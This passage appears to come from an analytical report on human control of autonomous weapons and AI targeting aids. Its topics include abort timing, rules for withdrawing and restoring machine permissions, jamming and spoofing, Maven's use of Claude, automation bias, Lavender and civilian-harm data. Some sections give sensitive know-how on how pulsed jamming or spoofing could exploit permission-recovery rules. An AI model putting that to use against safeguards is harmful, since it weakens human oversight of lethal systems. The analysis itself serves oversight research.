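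The doctrine ensures that there is always a commander to ask, but it doesn't settle which one. In White's case, candidates include the tactical director, his battalion commander, whoever decided to combine standby launchers with automatic software, and the generals who approved short training. *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), by the American advocacy group ARI, treats brittle and opaque software as a design problem rather than an operator's problem, because most of the conditions for oversight are fixed once a system is in service. ARI wants systems certified before the government awards a contract, so that their weaknesses are known in advance. That argument applies well to Patriot's all-or-nothing automatic mode, but not to the missing codes, the communications equipment still in transit or the use of standby as a safety catch, all of which arose in the field.

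Part of the disagreement comes from using one word for both accountability and blame. Being accountable means having to explain what happened and put it right, and a commander can be accountable without having done anything wrong. Blame requires that the person could reasonably have acted otherwise. A practical test is whether another officer with the same training, in the same position, would probably have given the same order. Hawley's account suggests that many would have, which is a good reason not to punish the director.

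This test excuses the director's superiors less easily than the director, because they had more time. They were also following the Army's habits, so the test can still be used to excuse everyone in turn. But the director had seconds to remember what "ready" would do in automatic mode, whereas the officers who introduced the standby arrangement after the Tornado was shot down had up to ten days to work it out and tell the crews. According to Hawley, the Army's board proposed to reprimand the director, who had given the last order.

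## How is access withdrawn, and when may it return?

The Army's board recommended a reprimand over Nathan White's death because it thought the tactical director could have aborted the interceptor in flight. An abort is the last chance to withdraw a machine's access to a weapon, and it usually leaves the least time. People can also withdraw access earlier, by ordering a halt, closing one function or letting a permission expire. Software can automatically disable its own functions when its link or sensors fail. Someone then has to decide which functions the machine regains once the fault clears, and how soon.

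### Halting, closing and expiring

American air defence crews have separate orders for halting an engagement, which differ in what happens to missiles already in the air. After "cease fire", the crew stops shooting at an aircraft but keeps tracking it, and missiles in flight continue to the target. "Hold fire" is the emergency order. The crew must stop shooting and, if the equipment allows it, also stop missiles in flight from hitting the target. A commander who has just learned that a target is friendly therefore needs "hold fire". Unfortunately, the name is very close to "weapons hold", which still lets a crew fire in self-defence.

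The effect of an abort on the example aircraft depends on whether the missile has been released. Before release, an abort can take the truck off the list or power down the missile. After release, it works only if the missile can still receive commands, and many missiles that home in by themselves cannot.

The pilot can also close a single function. Closing function 9 prevents weapon release but keeps the camera pointed at the truck, so the attack can resume without a new search. Patriot units in Iraq similarly put their launchers on standby. A rule requiring new consent whenever a launcher came back from standby would have prevented the accident that Hawley describes.

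An expiry limit works without a link or an attentive pilot. Consent to attack the truck lapses after 60 seconds, and permission to attack anything ends at the edge of the box. But the geographic limit works only if the aircraft's position reading is correct, and an enemy can broadcast false satellite navigation signals (spoofing). Romano, Lo and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing the Effects of Detected GNSS Spoofing Patterns on an Aircraft*, simulated spoofing of an uncrewed aircraft and found that some patterns made it crash, and that an independent source of heading helped to prevent crashes. A subtler false signal might leave the aircraft flying normally while it treats a village outside the box as inside it. Zhu, Cummings and colleagues (2019), in *Operator Strategy Model Development in UAV Hacking Detection*, proposed that a person check the drone's satellite position by locating it from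 the video, which is possible only while the video link works.

### Twelve seconds to stop a missile

Suppose the pilot has allowed the aircraft to release a missile unless the pilot vetoes it, and the aircraft sends a warning 12 seconds before release. The illustrative times below are for a pilot who is watching the screen and for one who is talking to another crew.

| Stage | Watching the screen | On the radio |
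|---|---|---|
| The warning reaches the ground | 1.5 s | 1.5 s |
| The pilot notices it | 2 s | 10 s |
| The pilot decides | 5 s | 5 s |
| The pilot presses abort | 1 s | 1 s |
| The command reaches the aircraft | 1.5 s | 1.5 s |
| The software cancels the release | 0.5 s | 0.5 s |
| Total | 11.5 s | 19.5 s |

The watching pilot stops the missile with half a second to spare, while the pilot on the radio is 7.5 seconds late. Eliminating the link delay in both directions would save that pilot only 3 seconds, so the abort would still arrive 4.5 seconds after release. A longer warning or a second person watching the screen would help more.

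ARI wants Congress to require at least five seconds for a human decision before an autonomous weapon kills. Operational commanders could waive the rule, and it would not cover some time-critical defence. Its effect would depend largely on when the five seconds start. If they start when the aircraft sends its warning, the link and the cancellation take 3.5 seconds, leaving 1.5 to notice, decide and press a button. If they start when the warning appears on the screen, the watching pilot has all five seconds but needs eight. The minimum would rule out weapons that give a supervisor no time at all, but it would not guarantee enough time for a veto.

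### A veto on paper

The number of warnings matters as much as the time each one takes. At eight seconds per warning, a pilot can handle at most 7.5 a minute. If four aircraft together send ten a minute, the pilot must leave at least a quarter of them unhandled, even though the screen shows an abort button for each. Real warnings also arrive in bunches, so the unhandled share would be higher.

The Cipher Brief's *Human vs Machine Operational Realities from Ukraine's Frontline* describes human safeguards that exist in name only once the number of targets and the pace of fighting exceed what an operator can review. The operator could keep up by pressing the button faster, but that defeats the purpose of the veto. *Regulating human control over autonomous systems*, a 2020 study of American rules, notes that someone who only presses a button by reflex exercises little, if any, judgement.

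In a June 2026 article for the Modern War Institute, Oktenli argues that a machine acts without authority in practice if it completes an action before a person could have intervened, and that the commander then answers for a decision he or she never made. He adds that an enemy can plan around supervision that comes too late. An armed force could check for this problem by timing its crews under a realistic workload. If one response in twenty takes longer than the warning allows, crews cannot veto the machine's action in those cases.

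### Approval by a deadline

Oktenli proposes reversing what happens when the pilot is late. Before a high-stakes action, the machine would wait a set time for approval and abort if none arrived. In the example, the pilot on the radio would miss the deadline, so the missile would stay on the aircraft.

This exchanges one kind of error for another. Suppose the software proposes 100 attacks, 90 on military trucks and 10 on civilian vehicles. The pilot answers in time for 60% of each group and never misjudges a target.

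| | Fires unless vetoed | Fires only if approved in time |
|---|---|---|
| Military trucks attacked | 90 | 54 |
| Military trucks missed | 0 | 36 |
| Civilian vehicles attacked | 4 | 0 |

The deadline saves four civilian vehicles but results in 36 missed trucks, so it is the better rule if one wrongful attack is worse than nine missed trucks. The ratio stays at nine however often the pilot is late, because lateness raises both kinds of error in proportion. It does change with the accuracy of the software's proposals. The choice of rule also depends on how much harm a miss does. The aircraft may find a missed truck again an hour later, whereas a ship that misses an incoming missile may not survive.

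Oktenli accepts that the default should vary with the stakes. A machine might collect more sensor data or reposition by itself, but it would need a person's explicit approval to strike near protected civilian infrastructure. The operator would see only four outcomes: the machine acts, hands over to a person, holds or aborts.

A deadline doesn't reduce overload, though, and a pilot with too many requests will miss more of them. *Trust Is Not a Score* (2026), a proposal for controlling high-risk AI agents, proposes that each system's rules state the response deadline, who is accountable and who owns the safe fallback. The rules would also require tracking queue length and the reviewer's load. A force could use those figures to send fewer aircraft or add a second operator before missed requests accumulate.

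### When the link fails

A civilian drone that loses contact with its pilot may hover, land at once or fly back to its starting point, depending on its settings. According to Monitor.hr's *Kad dron odluči otići "na svoju ruku"*, automatic recovery depends on a working satellite receiver and compass. If the drone also loses its navigation data, it drifts with the wind. An armed aircraft needs a rule for its weapons as well as its movement.

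The aircraft first has to recognise that the link has failed. In one common method, the ground station sends a short message every second, and the aircraft treats the link as lost after missing a set number in a row. If 5% of messages go missing at random, a limit of three would cause a false alarm on about one in seven 20-minute flights, and a limit of five on about one in 2,800. Jamming tends to block several messages in a row, so false alarms would be more frequent in practice.

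In the earlier example of the aid agency's truck, the link failed ten seconds after the pilot's approval and thirty seconds before release. With a limit of five misses and a rule that a lost link voids every outstanding consent, the aircraft would cancel the attack about fifteen seconds after the approval, without having or needing any information about the aid agency.

The table gives one possible set of rules for the aircraft's functions.

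| What fails | What the aircraft loses | What it keeps |
|---|---|---|
| The link to the pilot | Radar, preparing and releasing missiles, any consent already given | Everything else, with recommendations stored for later |
| Satellite navigation | Computing target positions, recommendations, preparing and releasing missiles | Camera, detection, tracking, and a course home by compass |
| The camera picture | Detection, identification, tracking, recommendations, preparing and releasing missiles | Camera movement, course changes, radar with consent |

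In Ukraine, drones often continue an attack after losing the link to their operator instead of cancelling it. Dmytro Zhluktenko, an analyst with a Ukrainian drone regiment, says in 24 Канал's *Навіть попри те, що росіяни глушать зв'язок* (2026) that drones can complete a combat mission after Russian jamming cuts them off from the operator. The claim comes from a unit that uses such drones, but cancelling every attack when the link is lost would clearly defeat their purpose. In a test, a NATO-backed Swedish drone also picked and bombed its own target, using a map that people had drawn for it (Amir, 2026, *This NATO-backed drone AI picked its own target and struck it*).

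It is less clear how far such drones can operate alone. In Defense Daily's *Former Ukrainian Adviser Says Drones Still Lack Full Autonomy*, Kateryna Bondar, a former Ukrainian adviser now at the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington, says the technology still falls short of its promise. An expert in UNN's *Without GPS and constant communication* expects operators to keep guiding a drone to the target's area before it searches by itself. He warns that an error during a 200-kilometre flight without an operator could make the drone a threat to friendly forces or civilians.

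### Shrink at once, return slowly

Directive 3000.09 covers when a weapon must stop or seek new input, and Oktenli's August 2026 article for the Modern War Institute discusses what should happen afterward. He describes an armed drone whose datalink drops, whose satellite navigation becomes unreliable and whose view fills with smoke. The software correctly gives up its permission to attack. Then a clean position update arrives, or the link flickers back. If the rule for restoring permission is just the reverse of the rule for withdrawing it, full permission returns as soon as one measurement crosses its threshold.

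His rule is "Contract immediately, but recover deliberately". If any mandatory condition fails, the machine should lose permission at once. Restoring permission should require sustained good evidence, confirmation from an independent source, fresh input from an operator, or some combination of these. He says one clean frame should not erase "thirty seconds of corrupted evidence". He doesn't propose a single waiting time for all weapons, since a short-range defence against a mass attack can't wait as long as a drone near civilians.

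Without such a rule, a permission can flap, meaning it opens and closes repeatedly while a measurement hovers around its threshold. Suppose the software may recommend targets when its confidence is at least 70%, and the readings run 69, 71, 69, 71. The permission changes with every reading. Engineers prevent this with hysteresis, which means using one threshold for opening and another for closing. A thermostat, for example, may turn the heating on at 19 degrees and off at 21, and leave it as it is in between. If the permission closed below 70% and reopened only above 80%, those four readings would leave it closed.

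Flight control engineers face the same problem when they let a simple, proven controller take over from a complex one. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) describes a monitor that detects when a safety limit is about to be breached and a switch that then hands control to the backup. In Auto GCAS, which keeps fighter aircraft from hitting the ground, the backup is a fixed manoeuvre that rolls the aircraft and pulls up. *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025) adds a minimum waiting time before the complex controller gets control back, because rapid switching can make a vehicle unstable even if each controller is stable on its own. The comparison with weapons is imperfect because holding fire can be fatal for a ship under attack, while pulling up is nearly always safe for an aircraft about to hit a hill.

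### Twelve readings, three rules

To compare the rules, suppose a camera delivers one reading a second, good (G) or bad (B), and the permission to release a missile starts open. The quick symmetric rule closes the permission after one bad reading and reopens it after one good reading. The slow symmetric rule requires three bad readings in a row to close it and three good ones in a row to reopen it. The asymmetric rule closes it after one bad reading and reopens it after three good ones in a row.

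| Second | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 | 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading | G | G | B | G | B | G | G | B | G | G | G | G |
| Quick symmetric | open | open | shut | open | shut | open | open | shut | open | open | open | open |
| Slow symmetric | open | open | open | open | open | open | open | open | open | open | open | open |
| Asymmetric | open | open | shut | shut | shut | shut | shut | shut | shut | shut | open | open |

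The quick rule changes state six times and would let the aircraft fire in second 4 because of one good reading between two bad ones. The slow rule never withdraws permission, so the aircraft could fire during all three bad readings. The asymmetric rule changes state only twice, but it withholds permission for five seconds while the camera is working, and a truck could reach cover in that time.

### What the simulations found

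Oktenli's articles argue for a requirement but report no trials. The nearest independent test is in *Trust Responsive Runtime Authorization for Agentic AI*, by Shihab, Felde and colleagues (2026), who used artificial data and no weapon or real software agent. They generated 100 series of measurements, each with a stable period, 20 intervals of degraded conditions and a recovery. A score combining trust, stability and risk determined which of six permission levels the conditions supported.

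The asymmetric rule lowered the machine's permission level at once if its score fell by more than 0.10 in one interval, and raised it by one step after three good readings in a row. The symmetric rule needed three readings in a row to move the level in either direction. The table gives the average number of degraded intervals, out of 20, in which each rule left the machine with more permission than its score supported.

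| How the score fell | Asymmetric rule | Symmetric rule |
|---|---|---|
| All at once | 0.8 | 9.8 |
| Over 5 intervals | 18.9 | 10.1 |
| Over 10 intervals | 18.2 | 10.3 |
| Over 20 intervals | 15.9 | 9.9 |

The asymmetric rule did much better after a sudden failure but much worse after a gradual one. It responded to how fast the score fell, so a slide from 0.60 to 0.30 in steps of 0.03 would never have triggered it. Slowly thickening smoke could cause such a slide in a real sensor's score, as could an enemy who shifts a false satellite position a few metres at a time. Shihab and colleagues suggest adding a trigger for low scores, but they haven't tested it. Oktenli's version would close a permission whenever a mandatory condition fails, which should avoid the flaw as long as each condition has a firm limit.

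During recovery, the asymmetric rule first raised the level after an average of 10.7 intervals, compared with 17.1 for the symmetric rule. It had probably dropped further, so its next step up was a lower one. More of its increases also came while trust was still below 0.60, a threshold Shihab and colleagues chose for the comparison. Requiring three good readings therefore does not guarantee a cautious recovery, and a designer would also have to check how high the readings were.

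*Authority-Governed UAV Autonomy for Contested Environments* (Oktenli, 2026) reports 250 simulated runs in a web browser, with spoofing, lost links and disagreeing sensors. The software detected a collapse in trust in under 200 milliseconds and changed its level of permission in about 150 milliseconds, but these are times on a simulated clock. *Quantifying the Sim-to-Real Governance Gap*, Oktenli's research proposal to the American defence agency DARPA, gives a rate of unsafe actions of 3.4% for his design, 18.7% for a switch to a backup controller and 42.3% for a single threshold.

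Oktenli reports these figures himself and has filed provisional patents on the design. He proposes 75 physical test runs with a small rover, in which an action would count as unsafe if it exceeded the speed or turn rate allowed at the current level. These tests would show whether the machine obeys its limits, but not whether the limits keep it from attacking the wrong vehicle. The lowest level disables the motors, which makes a rover safe but would bring down an aircraft.

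### Tying a permission to its evidence

Even when access is restored slowly, the machine can end up with permission to attack the wrong target. Suppose the pilot consents to an attack on truck 3, which then passes under a bridge. The camera loses the truck for three seconds, then picks up a vehicle on the far side. The picture is sharp, the link is working and the consent is valid for another 40 seconds, but the vehicle may be a bus that was already under the bridge.

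Oktenli wants each restored permission to stay tied to the evidence that justified it. The permission would include a record of the target track, the sensor image, the navigation data, the version of the recognition software and the rules in force. Before release, the aircraft would compare that record with its current state, and a mismatch would void the permission. *Trust Is Not a Score* similarly requires a new check of a component's eligibility before each action and after any change in the version of the rules.

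If consent lapsed whenever the image behind it changed, it would be useless, because a camera that takes 30 pictures a second replaces that image almost immediately. Designers therefore have to decide which changes matter. They might keep consent valid as new images arrive, but cancel it if the system loses track of the target for more than half a second. A truck at 60 kilometres per hour covers about 8 metres in that time, less than the length of many trucks, and 50 metres in three seconds. A stricter limit would send more requests to the pilot, and too many requests would again leave the pilot with a veto in name only.

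### Would jamming create a sanctuary?

An enemy who knows that a drone loses its permission to attack when its sensors degrade has a reason to jam all the time, since everything in the jammed area would be safe from attack. Oktenli raises this objection himself and replies that the enemy is already jamming, and that granting full permission on poor evidence "simply converts uncertainty into permission". The drone would keep the functions whose evidence was still sound, perhaps even permission to attack some kinds of target if several independent onboard sensors agreed.

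This reply reduces the rule's drawback but does not remove it. A convoy is still safe from attack by a drone that can watch it but not fire at it, though other weapons may use the drone's tracking data. Whether that is acceptable depends on the target and on what else is available.

Slow recovery gives better protection against firing on a false recovery, but it also makes it easier for an enemy to keep permission withdrawn by jamming. Oktenli does not discuss this drawback. He warns that with quick recovery, an enemy could use brief interference to influence when a weapon may act. But in the example with twelve readings, an enemy facing the quick rule has to spoil every reading to keep permission withdrawn. Under the asymmetric rule, spoiling one reading in three is enough, and under a rule that needs ten good readings, one in ten would be enough. Short pulses are also harder to locate than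 continuous jamming, as Oktenli notes.

Oktenli wants testers to attack the recovery rule and plot what the weapon is permitted to do over time under pulsed jamming. The Pentagon's test manual already calls for electronic attack and the study of degraded states, but according to him, it does not make the permission state over time a standard measurement.

### Must a person always be able to step in?

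Oktenli and many Ukrainian drone makers disagree about what a machine should do when nobody can reach it. The same disagreement is also part of the wider debate on meaningful human control. That phrase usually implies that a person understands the system and has the means and time to intervene. Hepworth and colleagues think this standard is wrong for war and propose "meaningful human command" instead.

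Hepworth and colleagues argue that if a weapon may act only while someone can stop it, the connection becomes an obvious target, and a jammer can disable every such weapon at once. Constant supervision also sacrifices much of the speed that forces want when they buy autonomous systems. Nor do armies run their human units this way. A platoon out of radio contact keeps working towards its commander's purpose within set limits, and the commander remains responsible. Hepworth and colleagues would delegate to machines within similar limits, after testing and certification to establish what each machine can handle.

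*Beyond Human-in-the-Loop*, published in August 2026 by the Lieber Institute, a law-of-war centre at West Point, makes a similar argument. It says the war in Ukraine has left human approval of every lethal engagement "effectively dead". It would base the human's legal responsibility on choosing the drone's program and marking the area on a map where that program may run. An officer with an hour to study a map may well exercise more judgement than a pilot with five seconds to veto a strike.

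Critics can accept all of this and still object that limits set in advance reflect only what somebody knew before launch. If a message arrives later saying that a truck belongs to an aid agency, a geographic limit can't take account of it. The comparison with a platoon is also weaker than it looks, since soldiers who lose their radio can still recognise a surrender or a hospital that nobody mentioned in their orders. INSS's *Autonomous Artificial Intelligence in Armed Conflict* argues that any military AI should have built-in correction mechanisms and ways to intervene. It warns that commanders who can't audit a system can only observe it, even if it performs well.

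Hepworth and colleagues illustrate their proposal with a fictional uncrewed vehicle that carries a wounded soldier to hospital. The commander tells it to report back with a recommendation if a change of route would lengthen the journey by more than 5%. A fallen tree blocks the track, and the detour adds 7%. The vehicle sends a message, detects that it hasn't got through, and takes the detour anyway. The commander approves the detour when the message arrives.

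The vehicle gained freedom when it lost contact, whereas Oktenli recommends that weapons lose it. That is reasonable for an evacuation, because waiting could kill the soldier and the detour harms nobody. The equivalent for the example aircraft would be to extend its 60-second consent on its own because the truck had taken a longer road. Hepworth and colleagues say their approach suits all military AI, including weapons, but they do not test it on a decision to fire in their story.

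How much control a commander gives up by delegating depends largely on how long the machine is out of contact. Suppose that news which would cancel an attack arrives at random, on average once every 100 minutes. A drone that loses its link for the last minute of its approach has about a 1% chance of missing such news. The chance rises to 18% after 20 minutes without contact, and to 55% after 80 minutes, the time it takes to fly 200 kilometres at 150 kilometres per hour. These figures are invented, but differences this large may mean that the two sides are often arguing about different weapons. A quadcopter that finishes its last few hundred metres under jamming is a fairly easy case for delegation. A drone that searches for targets without contact for an hour needs targets whose status is very unlikely to change, such as warships at sea.

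## Does approving a machine's target amount to deciding?

With advisory software, a person approves each target before anyone attacks it, so the operator never has to rush to stop a machine that is about to fire. But a commander who would have approved anything on the screen has not decided much about the particular target. An approval counts as a decision only if the person would probably have refused a bad target, which requires time, the freedom to say no and information that could reveal the mistake. Experiments since the 1990s show that people often accept wrong advice even with contrary evidence in front of them. The evidence from real wars is weaker, mainly because armed forces rarely disclose which strikes used the software.

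### From sensor feeds to the approval screen

The main American example is the Maven Smart System, built by the software company Palantir. According to Newsmax, the Pentagon began Project Maven in 2017 as a narrow experiment to help analysts search drone footage and has since expanded it into a system for managing targets and battles. GZERO Media's *How the US military uses AI to "find, fix, and finish" targets* (2026) reports that Katrina Manson, a Bloomberg reporter who wrote a book about the project, counts more than 179 data feeds flowing into it.

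Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, described Maven's use against Iran at a Palantir conference in March 2026. According to the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, Maven combined radar signals, satellite and drone imagery, electronic communications and other sources into one picture of the battlefield. It also identified the friendly unit best placed to strike a given target and generated courses of action, including the direction of attack and the munition. Staff plan strikes in Maven by clicking, dragging and dropping, and Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* reports that this cuts hours or days of work to minutes.

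These descriptions suggest roughly the following sequence for a truck that a drone has filmed.

| Stage | What the screen shows | What a person does |
|---|---|---|
| Collection | A map with contacts, imagery and friendly units | Looks over the area |
| Detection | A mark on the truck, with a label | Accepts or rejects it as a possible target |
| Pairing | The unit best placed to strike | Chooses a unit |
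| Planning | Courses of action, each with a munition | Chooses or changes one |
| Approval | The finished proposal | A commander approves or refuses the strike |

Maven covers functions 4, 5 and 7, as numbered for the example aircraft, with a human in the loop. It does not release weapons.

If the truck is mislabelled at the second stage, everything added later depends on that mistake. By the time the commander sees the proposal, it has a unit, a plan and a weapon attached, which can make it look better founded than the original identification was. The person best placed to catch the mistake is therefore whoever accepts the mark, who is usually much more junior than the commander.

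Users can also ask Maven questions in ordinary language. As of April 2026, this feature ran on Anthropic's Claude, although the Pentagon was preparing to replace it. Accounts differ on how close Claude came to choosing targets. The New York Times (2026) reported that Claude does not directly create targets but works with Maven and other software to identify points of interest. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* relays a claim that Claude suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day of the war. The two reports may describe the same work, since a point of interest becomes a target once somebody accepts it.

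### Seconds per target

Before the Pentagon added language models, Maven could process around 1,000 targets a day, according to Manson. With them, the figure rose to 5,000. These are capacities, and most of what a system processes need not end in a strike. They still allow a rough calculation of how much human attention each target could receive. A day has 86,400 seconds, so with a number of reviewers on duty around the clock, each target gets

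86,400 × reviewers ÷ targets per day

seconds of one person's time.

| Reviewers on duty at all times | 1,000 targets a day | 5,000 targets a day |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 86 seconds | 17 seconds |
| 10 | 14 minutes 24 seconds | 2 minutes 53 seconds |
| 50 | 72 minutes | 14 minutes 24 seconds |

A headquarters with ten reviewers on duty would need fifty to give each target the same attention after the fivefold increase. Staffing the full day in eight-hour shifts would take 150 people instead of 30, not counting cover for breaks. If the staff stays the same size, the time per target falls by four-fifths.

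Fewer targets are struck than processed, but strikes have also been fast. American forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war with Iran. After three weeks, the pace had settled at 300 to 500 a day, according to Center for Strategic and International Studies figures cited by Newsmax. One commander approving 1,000 strikes in 24 hours without a break would have 86 seconds for each. Commanders probably have more time than that on an opening day, because staff can prepare the list beforehand and several commanders can share it. But preparation had also become faster. Drawing up a proposed target list could take staff hours in earlier conflicts, and much of that work took minutes with Maven, according to Zee News' *Did AI and preventable intelligence errors cause the Minab school strike*, which cites Bloomberg's investigation.

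Manson describes an army artillery targeter who was sceptical of the software at first, then came round to it, and eventually found himself clicking "accept, accept, accept" as potential targets appeared. He could see little of why the software had flagged them.

This story doesn't show that he accepted anything he should have refused. If 98 of every 100 proposals are right, a very careful reviewer will also click "accept" nearly every time. The careful reviewer and the careless one differ only in what they do with the other two, and the number of errors that get through depends on volume as well as care. Suppose reviewers catch 90% of wrong proposals at 1,000 a day, but only 60% at 5,000 because they have less time:

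At 1,000 a day: 1,000 × 0.02 × 0.10 = 2 wrong targets accepted.

At 5,000 a day: 5,000 × 0.02 × 0.40 = 40 wrong targets accepted.

In this invented case, a fivefold increase in volume produces twenty times as many wrong acceptances, with no change in the software's accuracy.

At a hearing in Washington on 16 September 2026, witnesses told Congress that human approval may not be enough to ensure control over AI-supported decisions (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). The American military maintains that commanders always make the final decision. Both can be right, because the military is describing who gives the approval, while the witnesses were questioning whether that approval ensures control.

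### How people come to accept wrong advice

Automation bias leads to two kinds of error. In an error of commission, the person follows a wrong recommendation, for example by accepting a bus as a military truck. In an error of omission, the person fails to act because the software didn't report something, such as a sign that a building has become a school. Errors of omission are harder to notice afterwards because the person didn't click on anything.

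In *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999), Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick had students perform a simulated flying task, some with a very reliable but imperfect automated aid and others with only their instruments. When the aid failed to report an event, 59% of responses with the aid were correct, compared with 97% without it. When the aid gave a wrong instruction, participants followed it about 65% of the time, even though working instruments in plain view contradicted it.

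Mary Cummings, a former Navy fighter pilot turned engineering researcher, argued in 2004 that a computer's proposed solution discourages people from looking for evidence against it, especially when time is short. She and Stephanie Guerlain then tested how many missiles one person could supervise. In their 2007 experiment, 42 US Navy personnel monitored 8, 12 or 16 simulated Tomahawk missiles and redirected them in flight to urgent new targets. With 16 missiles, performance fell on three measures, and so did awareness of the situation. Cummings and Guerlain suggested that performance drops markedly once an operator is busy more than 70% of the time.

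This experiment measured overload and did not isolate automation bias, but it gives a rough check on the table above. A reviewer who has 2 minutes 53 seconds per target and stays busy less than 70% of the time can spend about two minutes working on each. That might be enough to check a clear picture of a tank in a field, but it is not enough to find out what a building has been used for since somebody entered it in a database.

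Heath Ruff, Sundaram Narayanan and Mark Draper compared management by consent with management by exception in 2002. Twelve participants each supervised one, two or four simulated drones searching for targets, under both arrangements and under manual control. The software's advice was always right for some participants and right 95% of the time for others, but nobody told them which. Participants performed clearly better under management by consent than under either alternative, which favours the arrangement that Maven's users have. But the experiment involved only twelve people and at most four drones each, so it is weak evidence about someone who receives thousands of proposals a day.

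A much larger study found that the bias varies with a person's experience of AI. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn surveyed 9,000 adults in nine countries. Respondents identified aircraft as friendly or hostile, and could change their answers after receiving advice attributed to an AI or a human analyst. People with the least experience of AI were slightly averse to its advice. Those who knew a little were the most prone to automation bias, and the effect levelled off among those who knew the most. Whether people changed their answers also depended on the difficulty of the task, their confidence in themselves and whether the adviser was described as highly competent.

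The survey's respondents were ordinary adults with nothing at stake, so the effect may be larger or smaller among officers. The pattern is still worrying for armies, because a short introductory course could move a recruit from wary to overconfident.

Except for the survey, all these experiments are old, and their aids were far simpler than today's software. The closest modern test involved doctors. Ihsan Qazi, Ayesha Ali and colleagues (2025) asked 44 doctors in Pakistan to diagnose six cases with advice from ChatGPT. All the doctors had taken a 20-hour course on using AI. For half of them, the researchers planted errors in the advice on three cases. Those doctors averaged 73.3% on diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for the others. The doctors were free to ignore the advice, and a written diagnosis is easier to question than a mark on a blurred image, so the study gives little reason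 to think that professionals using current models are immune to bad advice. No comparable public trial has planted errors in a language model's targeting advice to serving officers.

### What reduced the bias, and what did not

The most obvious safeguard is a second person, but this did not help in a 2000 study by Skitka, Mosier and colleagues. Two-person crews were just as likely as people working alone to miss events that the automation did not report and to follow its wrong instructions. Two people looking at the same screen see the same omission, and each may assume that the other has checked. A second signature under a Maven proposal would probably add little unless the second reviewer used a different source.

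Training participants specifically about automation bias reduced their errors of commission but not their errors of omission. This makes sense, because a trained reviewer can ask whether the object on the screen is really a truck, but a warning to be careful doesn't tell anyone which missing fact to look for.

In another experiment, participants who were told they would have to answer for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions showed less automation bias. A headquarters could likewise review a sample of each person's approvals, but the reviewers would have to learn which ones had been wrong. If nobody investigates strikes properly, or the findings never reach the people who approved them, those people mostly have an incentive to be fast.

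In the experiments on transparency, participants sometimes became less complacent when they saw an agent's reasoning, which is consistent with the training results. An explanation can help someone judge the proposal on the screen, but it can't include facts that the software didn't have.

### Lavender

The best-known account of people approving a machine's targets with little checking concerns the Israeli army in Gaza. In April 2024, the journalist Yuval Abraham published an investigation in +972 Magazine and Local Call, based on interviews with six Israeli intelligence officers. They described a system called Lavender that rated people in Gaza by how likely they were to belong to an armed group. They said that early in the war it marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants, and that officers often spent about 20 seconds on a target before authorising a bombing, mainly to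 confirm that the person was a man.

At that rate, reviewing all 37,000 names would take

37,000 × 20 = 740,000 seconds,

or about 206 hours, which is roughly five weeks of work for one person. The officers also said that the army knew from a sample check that the system was wrong in about 10% of cases. If that rate held for the whole list, it would include about 3,700 people who should not have been on it.

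Checking that a target is male catches only mistakes that put a woman on the list. According to the officers, the system also flagged men who shared a name with a militant or had a phone that used to belong to one, and those men would all have passed the check. The check therefore could not detect most of the errors the officers knew about. If an approval counts as a decision only when the person would have refused a bad target, these approvals were not decisions about the target's identity.

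The army disputes the account. It said that it does not use an AI system to identify militants or predict who is one, and that Lavender is a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources. It also said that its rules require analysts to examine each target independently. The disagreement about Lavender is partly about words, because software that cross-references sources and ranks the results could fit both descriptions. The disagreement about how targets were checked is factual. The similar accounts of six officers are substantial evidence, but the officers were anonymous, and nobody outside the army has the records of how long each check took.

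### What Maven's early use can show

American forces used Maven in combat years before it became well known. *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (Shabibi, 2026) describes an October 2019 raid by special forces on the compound of Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, the leader of Islamic State, near the Syrian village of Barisha. Most of the surveillance aircraft were watching the compound. Maven detected a vehicle nearby that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack on it. The attack killed two men and blew off the arm of a third, Barakat, who later said the three were farm labourers on their way home from an olive press. The American military rejected his claim of harm, and the Pentagon never released the results of a second review.

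The software correctly detected a vehicle, but the commander had to judge during a raid whether the men inside were a threat. Maven changed what the commander had to decide, because without its detection there would apparently have been nothing to approve.

Airwars, a group that monitors civilian harm, has tried to look beyond single cases. In its *Maven's dawn* (2026), Shabibi compares alleged American strikes in Somalia in the two years before December 2017 with those in the two years after. Maven arrived at Somalia's Baledogle airbase that month, according to Manson. Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026) summarises the results.

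| | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Minimum civilian deaths | 25 | 79 |
| Strikes with reports of civilians killed or injured | About 1 in 7 | More than 1 in 5 |

Deaths more than tripled, but strikes also more than doubled. If deaths per strike had stayed the same, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians (153 × 25 ÷ 64). About 35 of the 54 additional deaths therefore correspond to the greater number of strikes, and 19 to more deaths per strike.

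The share of strikes that harmed civilians is the better measure of accuracy, but the evidence on it is thin. Civilians were harmed in about 9 of 64 strikes (one in seven) in one sample and about 31 of 153 (one in five) in the other. With samples this small, a difference this large would arise by chance roughly one time in four, even if nothing about the strikes had changed.

Looser rules for strikes are also a serious rival explanation for the increase. Shortly before Maven arrived, President Trump designated part of Somalia an "area of active hostilities". Strikes there had required near certainty that the target was present and that no civilians would be harmed. The administration loosened these requirements and let officers lower in the chain of command approve strikes. Any of these changes could have led to more strikes and more deaths without any software. More local reporting could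 also have raised the counts.

Shabibi acknowledges that other factors contributed and that secrecy about which strikes used AI makes the technology's role nearly impossible to establish. The analysis therefore cannot show that Maven caused the deaths. Harm in Somalia did not fall, which counts against a claim that the software visibly reduced it, but Maven might still have prevented some deaths while the looser rules caused many more.

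Manson's book gives one reason to doubt that it prevented many. Maven's first generation of models detected objects with less than 30% accuracy in new terrain and uncertain conditions, and at times with less than 10%. Those figures are not specific to Somalia, and the Pentagon had trained the models on drone footage from there. The software is also now almost a decade old.
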